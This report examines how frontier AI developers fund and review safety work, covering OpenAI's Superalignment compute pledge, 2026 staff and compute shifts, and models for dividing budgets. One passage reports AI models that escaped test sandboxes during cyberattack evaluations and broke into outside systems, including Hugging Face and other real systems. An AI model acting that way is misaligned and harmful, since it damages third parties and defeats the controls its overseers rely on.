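# Who decides and who checks safety spending inside AI developers

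## What safety budgets are and what independent review means

A safety budget is the staff, computing power and money that an AI developer assigns to safety work in a given period. Safety work covers testing what a model can do, reducing the harm it could cause and monitoring it in use. This report is mainly about frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies decide for themselves how large the budget is and which teams get it. Usually the executives who make those decisions, or people who answer to them, also judge whether the budget was enough. Independent review would give that judgement to people whose appointment, pay, budget and access do not depend on those executives.

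Developers publish few figures on their safety budgets, and readers need to know the total to interpret them. The safety share is the safety budget divided by a stated total, such as all staff or all computing power. A company with a tenth of its staff on safety may give safety a much smaller or larger share of its computing power.

### Staff, compute, money and time

A safety team needs people, compute, money and time. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips, which developers use to train models, run them for customers and study them. Money pays for salaries, data and outside testers. Time means the days between when a model is ready for testing and when the company releases it. Budgets don't list time, but even a well-staffed team with plenty of compute can do little in three days.

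Anthropic drew on several of these at once in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. All of this comes from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

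The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most serious risks and most testing methods. It also calls for enough compute to run tests for long enough, in parallel and repeatedly. Repeating tests matters because a software bug, or a model that refuses the task, can make the model look less capable than it is.

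Compute is often the scarcest of the four, partly because of its cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Roughly 70% of that went on compute, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries and everything else. Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's projections and calls the estimate somewhat speculative. It has firmer numbers for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Compute took about 57% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 15% for staff, and about 62% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, compared with 23% for staff.

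Compute is scarce for a safety team because every chip has other uses, not simply because it is expensive. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides a committed stock of compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and service to customers. Extra compute for safety has to come out of one of the other two. This also seems a reasonable picture of a real company over a few months, while its stock of chips is more or less fixed. Hiring is easier, since a company can take on another safety researcher without dismissing an engineer.

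### The kinds of safety work

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. In red-teaming, people try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model behave in line with human intentions and values, and to tell whether it does.

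Safeguards against misuse stop people from using a model for harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Monitoring means checking what models do during training or in use, often with other models. Security keeps intruders out of the company's systems and, above all, away from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards. Mitigation is developers' term for work that reduces a known risk, including safeguards, security and further training.

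Companies draw the outer boundary of safety work in different places. When OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for a safety fellowship, its priority areas included evaluation, robustness, mitigations, the oversight of AI agents, ethics and privacy-preserving methods. When Anthropic reassigned staff in November, it counted security among the safety projects. A fellowship notice doesn't show how a company organizes its own teams, so the two lists don't prove that the companies account for safety spending differently. But a safety budget that includes the security department will look much larger than one that leaves it out, even if the work is the same.

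### The total, the split and the request

A company makes three decisions about its safety budget: how much safety gets in total, how to split that among teams, and whether to grant a particular team's request for more during the year. Arguments about safety budgets tend to conflate these decisions, but different people make them, and a company can be generous in one and stingy in another.

The chief executive and a few senior colleagues typically set the total safety budget, and in ordinary company practice the board of directors approves it with the rest of the annual budget. Compute used for safety can't also serve customers or capability research, so setting the total also means deciding which of them gets less. In Gan's model, taking the compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. The delay leaves more time for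 safety knowledge to build up, but customers wait longer for better models.

A board committee whose members do not work for the chief executive is the natural reviewer of the total safety budget. Six companies agreed to something close to this in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should have an internal team to oversee its safety controls, an outside party to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both. Because the accord is about controls, the committee will learn about budgets only if somebody includes them in the reports. The EU code addresses resources more directly. Its signatories promise that their "management bodies" will oversee the staff, money, information and compute that go to the people responsible for risk. But the code uses that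 term for both the executives and the board, so this promise alone does not prevent executives from doing the review. The code also sets no amount, beyond stating that resources should be appropriate to the risk.

The heads of research and of safety, who know what each team is doing, usually decide how to split the safety budget between teams. A reviewer needs more technical knowledge to check the split than to check the total, because the question is whether, say, another ten people would do more good in red-teaming or in monitoring. Outside specialists or an internal audit unit could judge that. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that such a unit reports to the board and is organisationally independent of senior management.

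Requests for compute during the year go to whoever controls the chips. At OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Fortune (2024), relying on unnamed sources, reported that the company reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. These decisions are the hardest for an outsider to review, because a refusal leaves little record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer keep a database of all the compute it uses, with the type of work and the chip-hours for every job. A reviewer could use it to see what ran, but would need the requests, answers and reasons to learn which experiments never ran because an executive refused them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,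 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would let auditors see decision logs and meeting notes as well as compute accounts.

### Five tests of independence

Engineers who check the software in spacecraft and submarines had to define independence long before AI companies did. A US National Research Council committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in 1993 called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of such checking. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the committee divided it into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers did not build the system and form their own view of it, with their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers'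 budget, so they cannot divert it or use it to apply pressure. NASA still uses nearly the same division in its software handbook, with technical, managerial and cost layers.

These three parts carry over to AI, but they leave something out. In the committee's strongest arrangement the customer, such as the US Navy, hires or supplies the checkers, and the customer can demand to see everything and refuse delivery. A frontier developer builds its models on its own account and sells them to millions of people, none of whom is in that position. So a reviewer's access, and what the reviewer can do with a bad finding, need tests of their own. That gives five:

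- Appointment: who chooses the reviewer, and who can dismiss them?
- Pay: whose money is it, and can the people under review stop it?
- Budget: who decides how many staff, how much compute and how many days the reviewer gets?
- Access: which models, records and people can the reviewer see?
- Power: can the reviewer change the decision, or at least publish what they found?

Technical independence comes before all of these, because someone who built the safeguard or drew up the budget cannot usefully review it.

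A reviewer's pay can be independent of the developer even when its budget is not. For example, a charity might pay an outside evaluator in full while the developer allows the evaluator only two days with the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that the next contract depends on a favorable report. Few outsiders can stop a release, so the weaker power to publish findings is sometimes a more realistic test of independence. Under the EU code, outside evaluators can keep control over the publication of their findings, within the limits of confidentiality.

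The safety team, the reviewer and the funds can each be independent without the others. The safety team is independent if it does not report to the managers whose models it tests. The reviewer checks whether the team had enough to do its work. The funds are independent, and can be called a protected budget, if those managers cannot cut or redirect them. For example, the safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But part of the money for its checking came from the programme, so the National Academies committee judged that it was not financially independent.

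Independence can also delay findings. The Air Force told the same committee that they took longer to arrive the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work. Checkers who sit among the developers and report to the same managers give quick feedback but risk unconsciously approving the group's mistakes. The committee called this "embedded" checking and hardly counted it as independent. The word has a different meaning in the AI debate, where an embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator may well face similar peer pressure. Their independence depends on the other four tests, above all on who appoints and pays the evaluator.

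### An invented case

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. The head of its red team reports to the vice-president responsible for the release date. In early May, the team finds a way around the safeguards against misuse. The head asks for three more weeks and twice the compute to learn whether the method works widely or only in the few cases the team has tried. The vice-president allows four days and no extra compute. After four days, the team truthfully reports that the evidence is inconclusive, and the company releases the model on 1 June.

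Nobody in this case suppressed a finding. The vice-president did not alter the report and had no need to, because four days was too little time to find anything that could put the date at risk.

The red team has very good access, probably better than most outside evaluators would have, but it fails every other criterion for independent review. The vice-president appointed the team's head, sets her pay, decides how much compute and how many days the team gets, and can ignore its memo, which the head has no right to publish.

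One fix is to move the team under a different executive. The EU code presumes that a company has divided responsibilities properly if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Moving the team would help with appointment and pay. But if its compute still came out of the vice-president's allotment, the company would have repeated the Shuttle arrangement, in which an independent team lacked independent funding. A protected budget would solve the compute problem, but it would also have to guarantee a minimum number of testing days, or the release date would still limit testing. Hiring an outside evaluator would add a new perspective but little independence if the vice-president picked the firm and signed the contract.

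None of these repairs includes a review of the refusal. The red team was reviewing the model, but no one was reviewing the vice-president's decision to give the team four days. A board committee could review that decision if it received the request and the answer before 1 June and had the authority to move the date.

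## How staff, computing power and money reach safety teams

Whether an AI developer grants a safety team's request for resources depends on what the company planned for the year, what it has since promised other teams, and who argues for the safety team when chips run short. Most of the published detail about these decisions concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

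### From the yearly plan to a request for chips

A safety team usually starts the year with a number of approved jobs, some money and a share of the company's compute. The jobs and money are fairly stable because hiring takes months and much of the money goes on salaries. Compute is the easiest of the three to take away, because a chip that runs a safety experiment in the morning can train a product in the afternoon. The frustrations that OpenAI researchers described to the press in 2024 and 2026 were about chips and, in one case, staff, but not money.

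OpenAI reviewed compute allocations every quarter, so a team's share was never fixed for the whole year. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could request extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune). The "credits" that The Irish Times described in 2026 may be the same arrangement under a newer name. Either way, a researcher submits a request and a senior executive grants all, part or none of it.

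Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Bloomberg podcast in September 2026 that allocating compute was the hardest problem at the company. According to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), he also said that he does as little of it as he can. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, make the decisions about research compute. Chen's interview for Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) covered ranking 300 internal projects in a lab of about 500 people.

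OpenAI's safety staff have reportedly worked under Chen as well since early 2026, while security reports to Brockman. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the small website Intelligibberish that cites The Information. If it is right, the executive who argues for safety's share of chips also argues for every other research team's share.

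Competition for computing power is severe. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes Brockman as saying in April 2026 that the company would not have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out difficult tasks. He was talking about products, but a safety project that needs the same computing power can be denied it even if no one opposes the project.

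How often executives refuse is hard to establish. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. Some of the complaints came from the teams that made video and image generators, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI handles requests for compute than of how it treats safety research. Chen rejected the description and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true, since long-term research can include research on language models and Chen gave no breakdown.

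Leaders may also refuse a request for resources because they sincerely think other research is more promising. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January 2026 after seven years, had wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership turned down his appeals for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki thought the existing approach more promising. He may have been right. A safety team's request can likewise be refused because the experiment is badly designed or because the company needs the chips for a launch, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which.

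A partial grant can be nearly as bad as a refusal. Suppose a red team suspects that a trick gets past a model's safeguards about once in 50 attempts, and asks for enough compute to try it 200 times. If the team is right about the rate, 200 attempts would give it a 98% chance of seeing the trick work at least once. If the executive grants a quarter of the compute, the team can make only 50 attempts and the chance falls to 64%. The team would see nothing more than a third of the time, and might then report that the safeguard held. Some research cannot be scaled down at all. An alignment method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so a team that has only enough compute to test the small one learns little about the model that people will use.

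A safety team that receives its full allocation may still lose some of it during the year if company leaders change priorities. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. According to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind its chatbot.

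### The pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control a superintelligence, meaning an AI system more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

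In a shorter version of the announcement, OpenAI said that it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of the compute secured so far "to this effort". It mentioned the four years only as the deadline for solving the problem. A reader of this version could easily conclude that the new team would get a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

The team's compute never came close to 20%, according to the half-dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. They said that executives also routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team did publish one well-known result in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the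 shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work afterwards, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win an argument about compute. If they are right, the team's access to the compute OpenAI had publicly promised depended on one man's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning, which would mean the company was falling short even while Sutskever was in favour.

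All of these people were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for company shares they had already earned. Anyone close to a team that wanted more chips also has a reason to describe the refusals as unfair. But Leike made part of the complaint under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he posted publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His post supports the claim that there was a shortage but does not establish how large it was.

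A figure appeared only in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew's summary, they reported that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This is consistent with the account of Kahn's sources, who gave no figure but said the share was nowhere near 20%. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, found the investigation mostly fair but thought it framed some events to look more suspicious than necessary.

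If Farrow and Marantz's figure of 1% to 2% counts chips, the team's share of the actual computation was smaller, because its chips were reportedly old and older chips do less work in an hour. For example, if the team had 2% of the chips and these ran at a third of the speed of the rest, it would have had about 0.7% of the company's processing capacity. If the figure already measures computation, no correction is needed.

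In the summer of 2024, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. The company replied that it had promised at least 20% of the compute it "had secured", over "a multi-year period", and that it was still keeping the promise. It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman said the same in public.

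OpenAI's 2023 text partly supports this reply, since the company wrote that many teams would contribute. But it wrote that they would contribute to aligning superintelligence, which is a much narrower field than safety in general. Filtering dangerous requests to today's chatbot, for instance, is safety work but has little to do with controlling a future system more intelligent than humanity. The reply also replaced four years with an unstated number of years, and it doesn't address Kahn's reporting on the refusals. A company could spend a fifth of some stock of compute on safety and still have given too little to the team it had created for the hardest part of the problem.

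### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. These schedules differ much more than they seem to, because a frontier developer's compute grows fast.

Suppose that OpenAI had compute C in the first year after the pledge, that this was also what it had "secured to date", and, purely for illustration, that its compute tripled every year. Its compute over the four years would then be C, 3C, 9C and 27C, a total of 40C. The table shows how much compute the pledge would provide under four interpretations.

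| What OpenAI promised | First year | Total over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 0.2C (20%) | 8C | 20% |
| A fifth of first-year compute, repeated every year | 0.2C (20%) | 0.8C | 2% |
| A fifth of first-year compute, spread evenly over four years | 0.05C (5%) | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| A fifth of first-year compute, mostly delivered in the fourth year | 0.01C to 0.02C (1–2%) | 0.2C | 0.5% |

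The most generous interpretation implies 40 times as much compute as the least generous. Most of the gap comes from growth in compute. If compute had stayed the same for four years, setting aside a fifth of the first year's compute every year would have come to 20% of the four-year total, and spreading that fifth over the four years would have come to 5%. If compute had doubled every year instead of tripling, the shares would have been about 5% and 1.3%.

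OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023. Many people took it to mean a fifth of each year's compute, but the wording excludes anything OpenAI bought later. It is unclear whether "compute" meant machines or an amount of processing. If it meant machines, OpenAI would reserve a fifth of those it had in 2023 for safety researchers for four years. If it meant processing, OpenAI would owe a fifth of one year's processing on all its 2023 machines, and could deliver it in instalments. The first reading commits four times as much processing in total, a difference an ordinary reader would probably not notice.

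OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months, so the reported 1% to 2% can only be compared with the first-year column. If OpenAI had promised a fifth of each year's compute, or a fifth of first-year compute every year, the team should have had 20% in its first year, at least ten times the reported share. If OpenAI was spreading the compute evenly, the team should have had 5%, still well above the reported share. The 2% in the last column is a share of four years of compute, most of which did not exist yet when the team closed, so matching that number does not show that OpenAI kept its word.

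Only the delayed version fits the reported figure. Under that version, OpenAI would still have owed between 0.14C and 0.17C in the fourth year, or 0.5% to 0.6% of the 27C available that year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil the literal promise with a small share of its compute. Because that share shrinks the longer a company waits, this kind of promise is a poor way to supply a team that needs chips now.

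If the pledge covered all safety work, as OpenAI told the senators, then Superalignment's share of computing power cannot show whether the company kept it. That would depend on what OpenAI counts as safety work. Monitoring might count, for example, and OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to state a number of chip-hours per year on a given type of chip and list the work that qualified. If the company then refused a request, the team could have shown anyone the refusal and how much of the promised computing power it had not received.

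### One safety team or safety staff in every team

When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, it reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. This did not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. A company can keep safety staff in one central team with its own budget or spread them among the teams that build and run its models, and there are good arguments for each.

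A central safety team applies for chips in its own name. Its head knows what the team asked for and what it got, and colleagues notice if the team shrinks. If Superalignment's members had been scattered across a dozen product teams, it would have been much harder for anyone to say that a promise had failed. A central team can also work on problems that no product has yet, such as controlling a model that may exist in five years. A product manager has little reason to use this quarter's chips for that kind of research, so a central team is probably the only place for it.

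A central team is vulnerable because a few people can decide its fate. It may depend on one well-connected leader, as Superalignment apparently did, and the company can close it with a single announcement. OpenAI did this again in February 2026, when it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, according to Intelligibberish.

Safety staff who work inside a product team run their tests on the product's allotment of computing power, so they don't have to request chips separately. They also hear early about changes to the model and can fix problems while they are still easy to fix. Altman and Brockman seemed to favour something like this when they replied to Leike in 2024, writing that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took them to be giving much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on making later models safe. That view is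 defensible, and many engineers would share it, but it changes how safety staff spend their time, and research on distant problems is likely to get less of it.

Product managers also decide what comes first. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users, known as model policy, and left for Anthropic around the start of 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment, and the report doesn't describe her budget. Some of what makes a chatbot bad for these users may also keep them coming back, and more staff or chips would not settle whether the company should give that up.

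Spreading safety staff across teams also makes the safety budget harder to measure. When a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the same training run may also make the model more helpful, and an accountant would have to decide how much of the cost to count as safety spending. The New Yorker's reporters met a similar problem when they asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, meaning preventing AI from destroying humanity or permanently disempowering it. A representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Tech Brew repeats the remark as a sign of how far OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission. The remark is thin evidence, because the representative may not know what the researchers do, though a central team would have given the reporters someone to contact.

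A sensible company would probably use both arrangements. Product teams can build and run safeguards, while a central team does the long-term research and the tests that people under pressure to launch should not run. The central team would still need chips that the company could not reassign during a code red.

### Sudden moves in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models found an unknown vulnerability, escaped their internet restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, the models were looking for solutions to the test, and Hugging Face detected and stopped them.

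OpenAI reacted to the breach within weeks. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for doing well on tasks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September, Brockman told Bloomberg's podcast that the breach had led the company to slow several runs and make a "very painful" adjustment of its processes, according to Exame's Portuguese version of the interview.

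OpenAI mostly gave up time here. Stopping a training run frees its chips, but the company can use them for safety, customers or other research, so the pause alone doesn't show that safety's share of compute went up. The monitoring uses compute for as long as it runs, but that will last only if OpenAI keeps it running when chips are short.

Anthropic's largest reported move was the staff transfer that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November along with the delay to its next model. Mathur reports that the "dozens" who went first came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and inference (running a finished model). They went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The more than 100 who followed include some of the senior leaders of technical teams. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding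 Back New AI Models* describes them all as technical employees.

Brockman said the breach at Hugging Face changed things at OpenAI, but it is less clear that it caused Anthropic's decision. Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern lay behind the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the breach had already led Anthropic to review its own tests. The company found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, Asianet Newsable reported. Those discoveries probably influenced how many people Anthropic wanted in security four months later, though this is an inference.

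The figures are Anthropic's own counts of people. They can't be used to calculate the share of technical staff working on safety, because Amodei's "dozens" is inexact and neither figure comes with a total. They also don't include how much compute moved with the people. That matters a great deal for alignment research, where a newcomer can do little without chips, but less for security, where an experienced engineer from another team can start fairly soon on work like fixing the more than 18,000 security issues Anthropic says it found and fixed in its systems.

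Anthropic took some of the staff from pre-training just as it was postponing pre-training, so for those weeks the company may have lost less than the number of people moved would imply. Taking people from inference was a different kind of loss, because customers need the models to run every day. In Gan's terms, Anthropic took labour both from research on new capabilities and from service to customers. Gan's model is about compute, but the choice is similar when the scarce resource is engineers who know how to run thousands of chips at once.

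Amodei announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will experiment with a 14-day period in which nobody may use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety can go ahead once the company has cleared the model for internal use, so safety researchers would have the company's best research tool partly to themselves for up to two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but the 14-day period is Anthropic's own experiment and the company can change it.

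### What management gives, management can take back

These moves undercut the common excuse that companies refuse safety teams' requests because they lack chips or people. Such shortages are often real, and Brockman's remarks about compute are quite believable. But in 2026 OpenAI found it could stop training for two weeks, and Anthropic found more than 100 people for safety during the busiest competition in the industry's history. The requests of a 25-person team in 2023 and 2024 look small by comparison, and they probably failed because other things had priority.

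An emergency is a poor guide to how safety teams get resources in ordinary times. After a break-in, everyone agrees on what to fix, and even the researchers who lose their chips can see why. An alignment team that asks for resources in a quiet quarter can't count on that agreement, and some of its requests should be turned down. As a result, safety teams get resources most easily after something has gone wrong, although research that takes years needs them earlier.

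An executive who can move 100 engineers into safety in a week can move them out just as quickly, and is less likely to explain the second move publicly. Altman turned OpenAI towards ChatGPT in December 2025 with just a declaration, and the company ended Superalignment with just an announcement. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice in time or why he would then stop. In the essay thezvi was discussing, Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

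Anthropic has said that it will extend the pre-training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, ABC News reports. If it is satisfied, pre-training will begin, and the pre-training team will presumably want its engineers back. The executives who lent them out will decide whether they return.

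## Dividing resources among evaluation, red-teaming and other safety work

The engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in November went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and someone had to decide how many each area would get. A simple rule from economics is that the last unit spent on each kind of work should reduce expected harm by the same amount. A unit might be a month of an engineer's time or a thousand chip-hours. Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over all the outcomes. If one more engineer would prevent more harm in monitoring than the least useful engineer now prevents in red-teaming, the company should move someone from red-teaming to monitoring, and keep doing so until another move would no longer reduce expected harm.

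Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts spent on each kind of work, and let R be the total expected harm they prevent. For a fixed total budget, R is highest when ∂R/∂x₁ = ∂R/∂x₂ = … across every kind of work that receives funding. This assumes that each kind of work has diminishing returns. Research that can't be scaled down doesn't have them, so a company has to apply the rule to whole experiments.

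The rule concerns the value added by the last unit of resources, not the average value per unit. Red-teaming could be the most valuable safety work a company does, but its twentieth red-teamer might still add almost nothing.

### Why a developer can rarely check

Nobody can count the harm that safety work prevents, because that harm never happens. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The company would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if it didn't have the safeguard, and about a 95% chance if it did. It could learn almost nothing from a decade of experience about whether the safeguard was worth its cost. Alignment research is even harder to judge, because it may only be useful for models that don't exist yet.

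A developer can more easily compare two ways of doing the same job. Anthropic did this in 2026 for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Both tried to get past filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged its own system and published no costs, so the result shows a gain in speed and quality but not how much harm a dollar prevents.

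Anthropic also dropped a check that searched a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The check caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later run on another sample flagged nothing either. Stopping was probably right and is close to a textbook use of the rule. But a check can find nothing because the data is clean or because the check is weak, and planting a few bad examples in the data would help to tell which.

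Comparisons between different kinds of work rest much more on judgement. In May 2026 Anthropic moved resources from two long-range "moonshot" security projects to the general hardening of its systems, because it expected greater safety benefits there. This reasoning follows the rule but uses no numbers. The first phase of the moonshots slipped from 15 May to 30 September, and in October the company reported that it had broadly completed that phase. Anthropic had also written in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". If a company's view of a project can change that much in five months, its estimates of what the last unit of resources adds are rough at best.

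### Finding problems and fixing them

Evaluation and red-teaming find problems, and mitigation fixes them. The value of each depends on how much the company does of the other, so a manager can't judge the two budgets separately. In a simple model, the share of harm prevented is d × m, where d is the chance that the company finds a given hazard and m is the chance that it fixes a hazard it has found.

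Take a budget of 10 units, with x spent on finding and the rest on fixing, and let

d = 1 − e^(−x/5) and m = 1 − e^(−(10−x)/5).

Both curves rise quickly at first and then flatten. All the numbers are illustrative, and no developer has published data that could be used to estimate them.

| Spent on finding | Spent on fixing | Chance of finding (d) | Chance of fixing (m) | Share of harm prevented |
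|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

A company that spends 8 on finding hazards and 2 on fixing them prevents about a third less harm than one that splits the budget evenly, although it finds more hazards. At the 8-to-2 split, an extra unit spent on fixing would do about eight times as much good as one spent on finding. The table is symmetric, so a company that spends nearly everything on fixing does just as badly.

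Small departures from the even split lower the share very little. Moving one unit from fixing to finding lowers it from 0.40 to 0.38, while moving four lowers it to 0.15. A reviewer can therefore object to spending 9 units on finding and 1 on fixing without being able to say whether 5 and 5 is better than 6 and 4.

A developer that gets better at finding hazards has a reason to spend less on finding them and more on fixing them. If automation made each unit of finding twice as effective, the best division in this model would be about 4.2 units on finding and 5.8 on fixing. A company like Anthropic, whose red-teaming system does in two days what used to take weeks, may therefore need more engineers to fix the hazards it finds. In practice, though, a team that has just succeeded is more likely to ask for a bigger budget and get it.

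The model omits a lot. It counts all hazards as equally serious, when a company should care far more about some than others. Teams also tend to find the most obvious hazards first, and these may be the easiest to fix. Some protection doesn't depend on finding hazards. For example, good security protects an AI model's weights from theft even if nobody has found the particular hole a thief would have used. A company that finds a hazard it can't fix can also choose not to release the AI model, which takes no engineering but costs revenue.

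Timing matters too, because fixes can take months, and money for them is of little use if developers find the hazard a week before launch. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the safety team helped to add probes to the Gemini models. These are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe this as a complex change that touched many parts of Google's systems. They credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks, with getting work on mitigations started well before anyone needed them. Shah leads the safety team, which did much of the early work on the framework, so the two aren't neutral judges, but their point about lead times is plausible.

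### What pulls the division away from the rule

A company's leaders might understand all this and still end up with a lopsided division, because the people doing the work respond to what earns them credit. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays according to measurements, which are accurate for some tasks and poor or missing for others. If an hour of work is equally burdensome on every task, the worker will divide the hours so that the last one spent on each task brings the same reward, while the employer wants it to bring the same benefit. These divisions match only if rewards follow benefits, which they can't do where the employer has nothing to measure.

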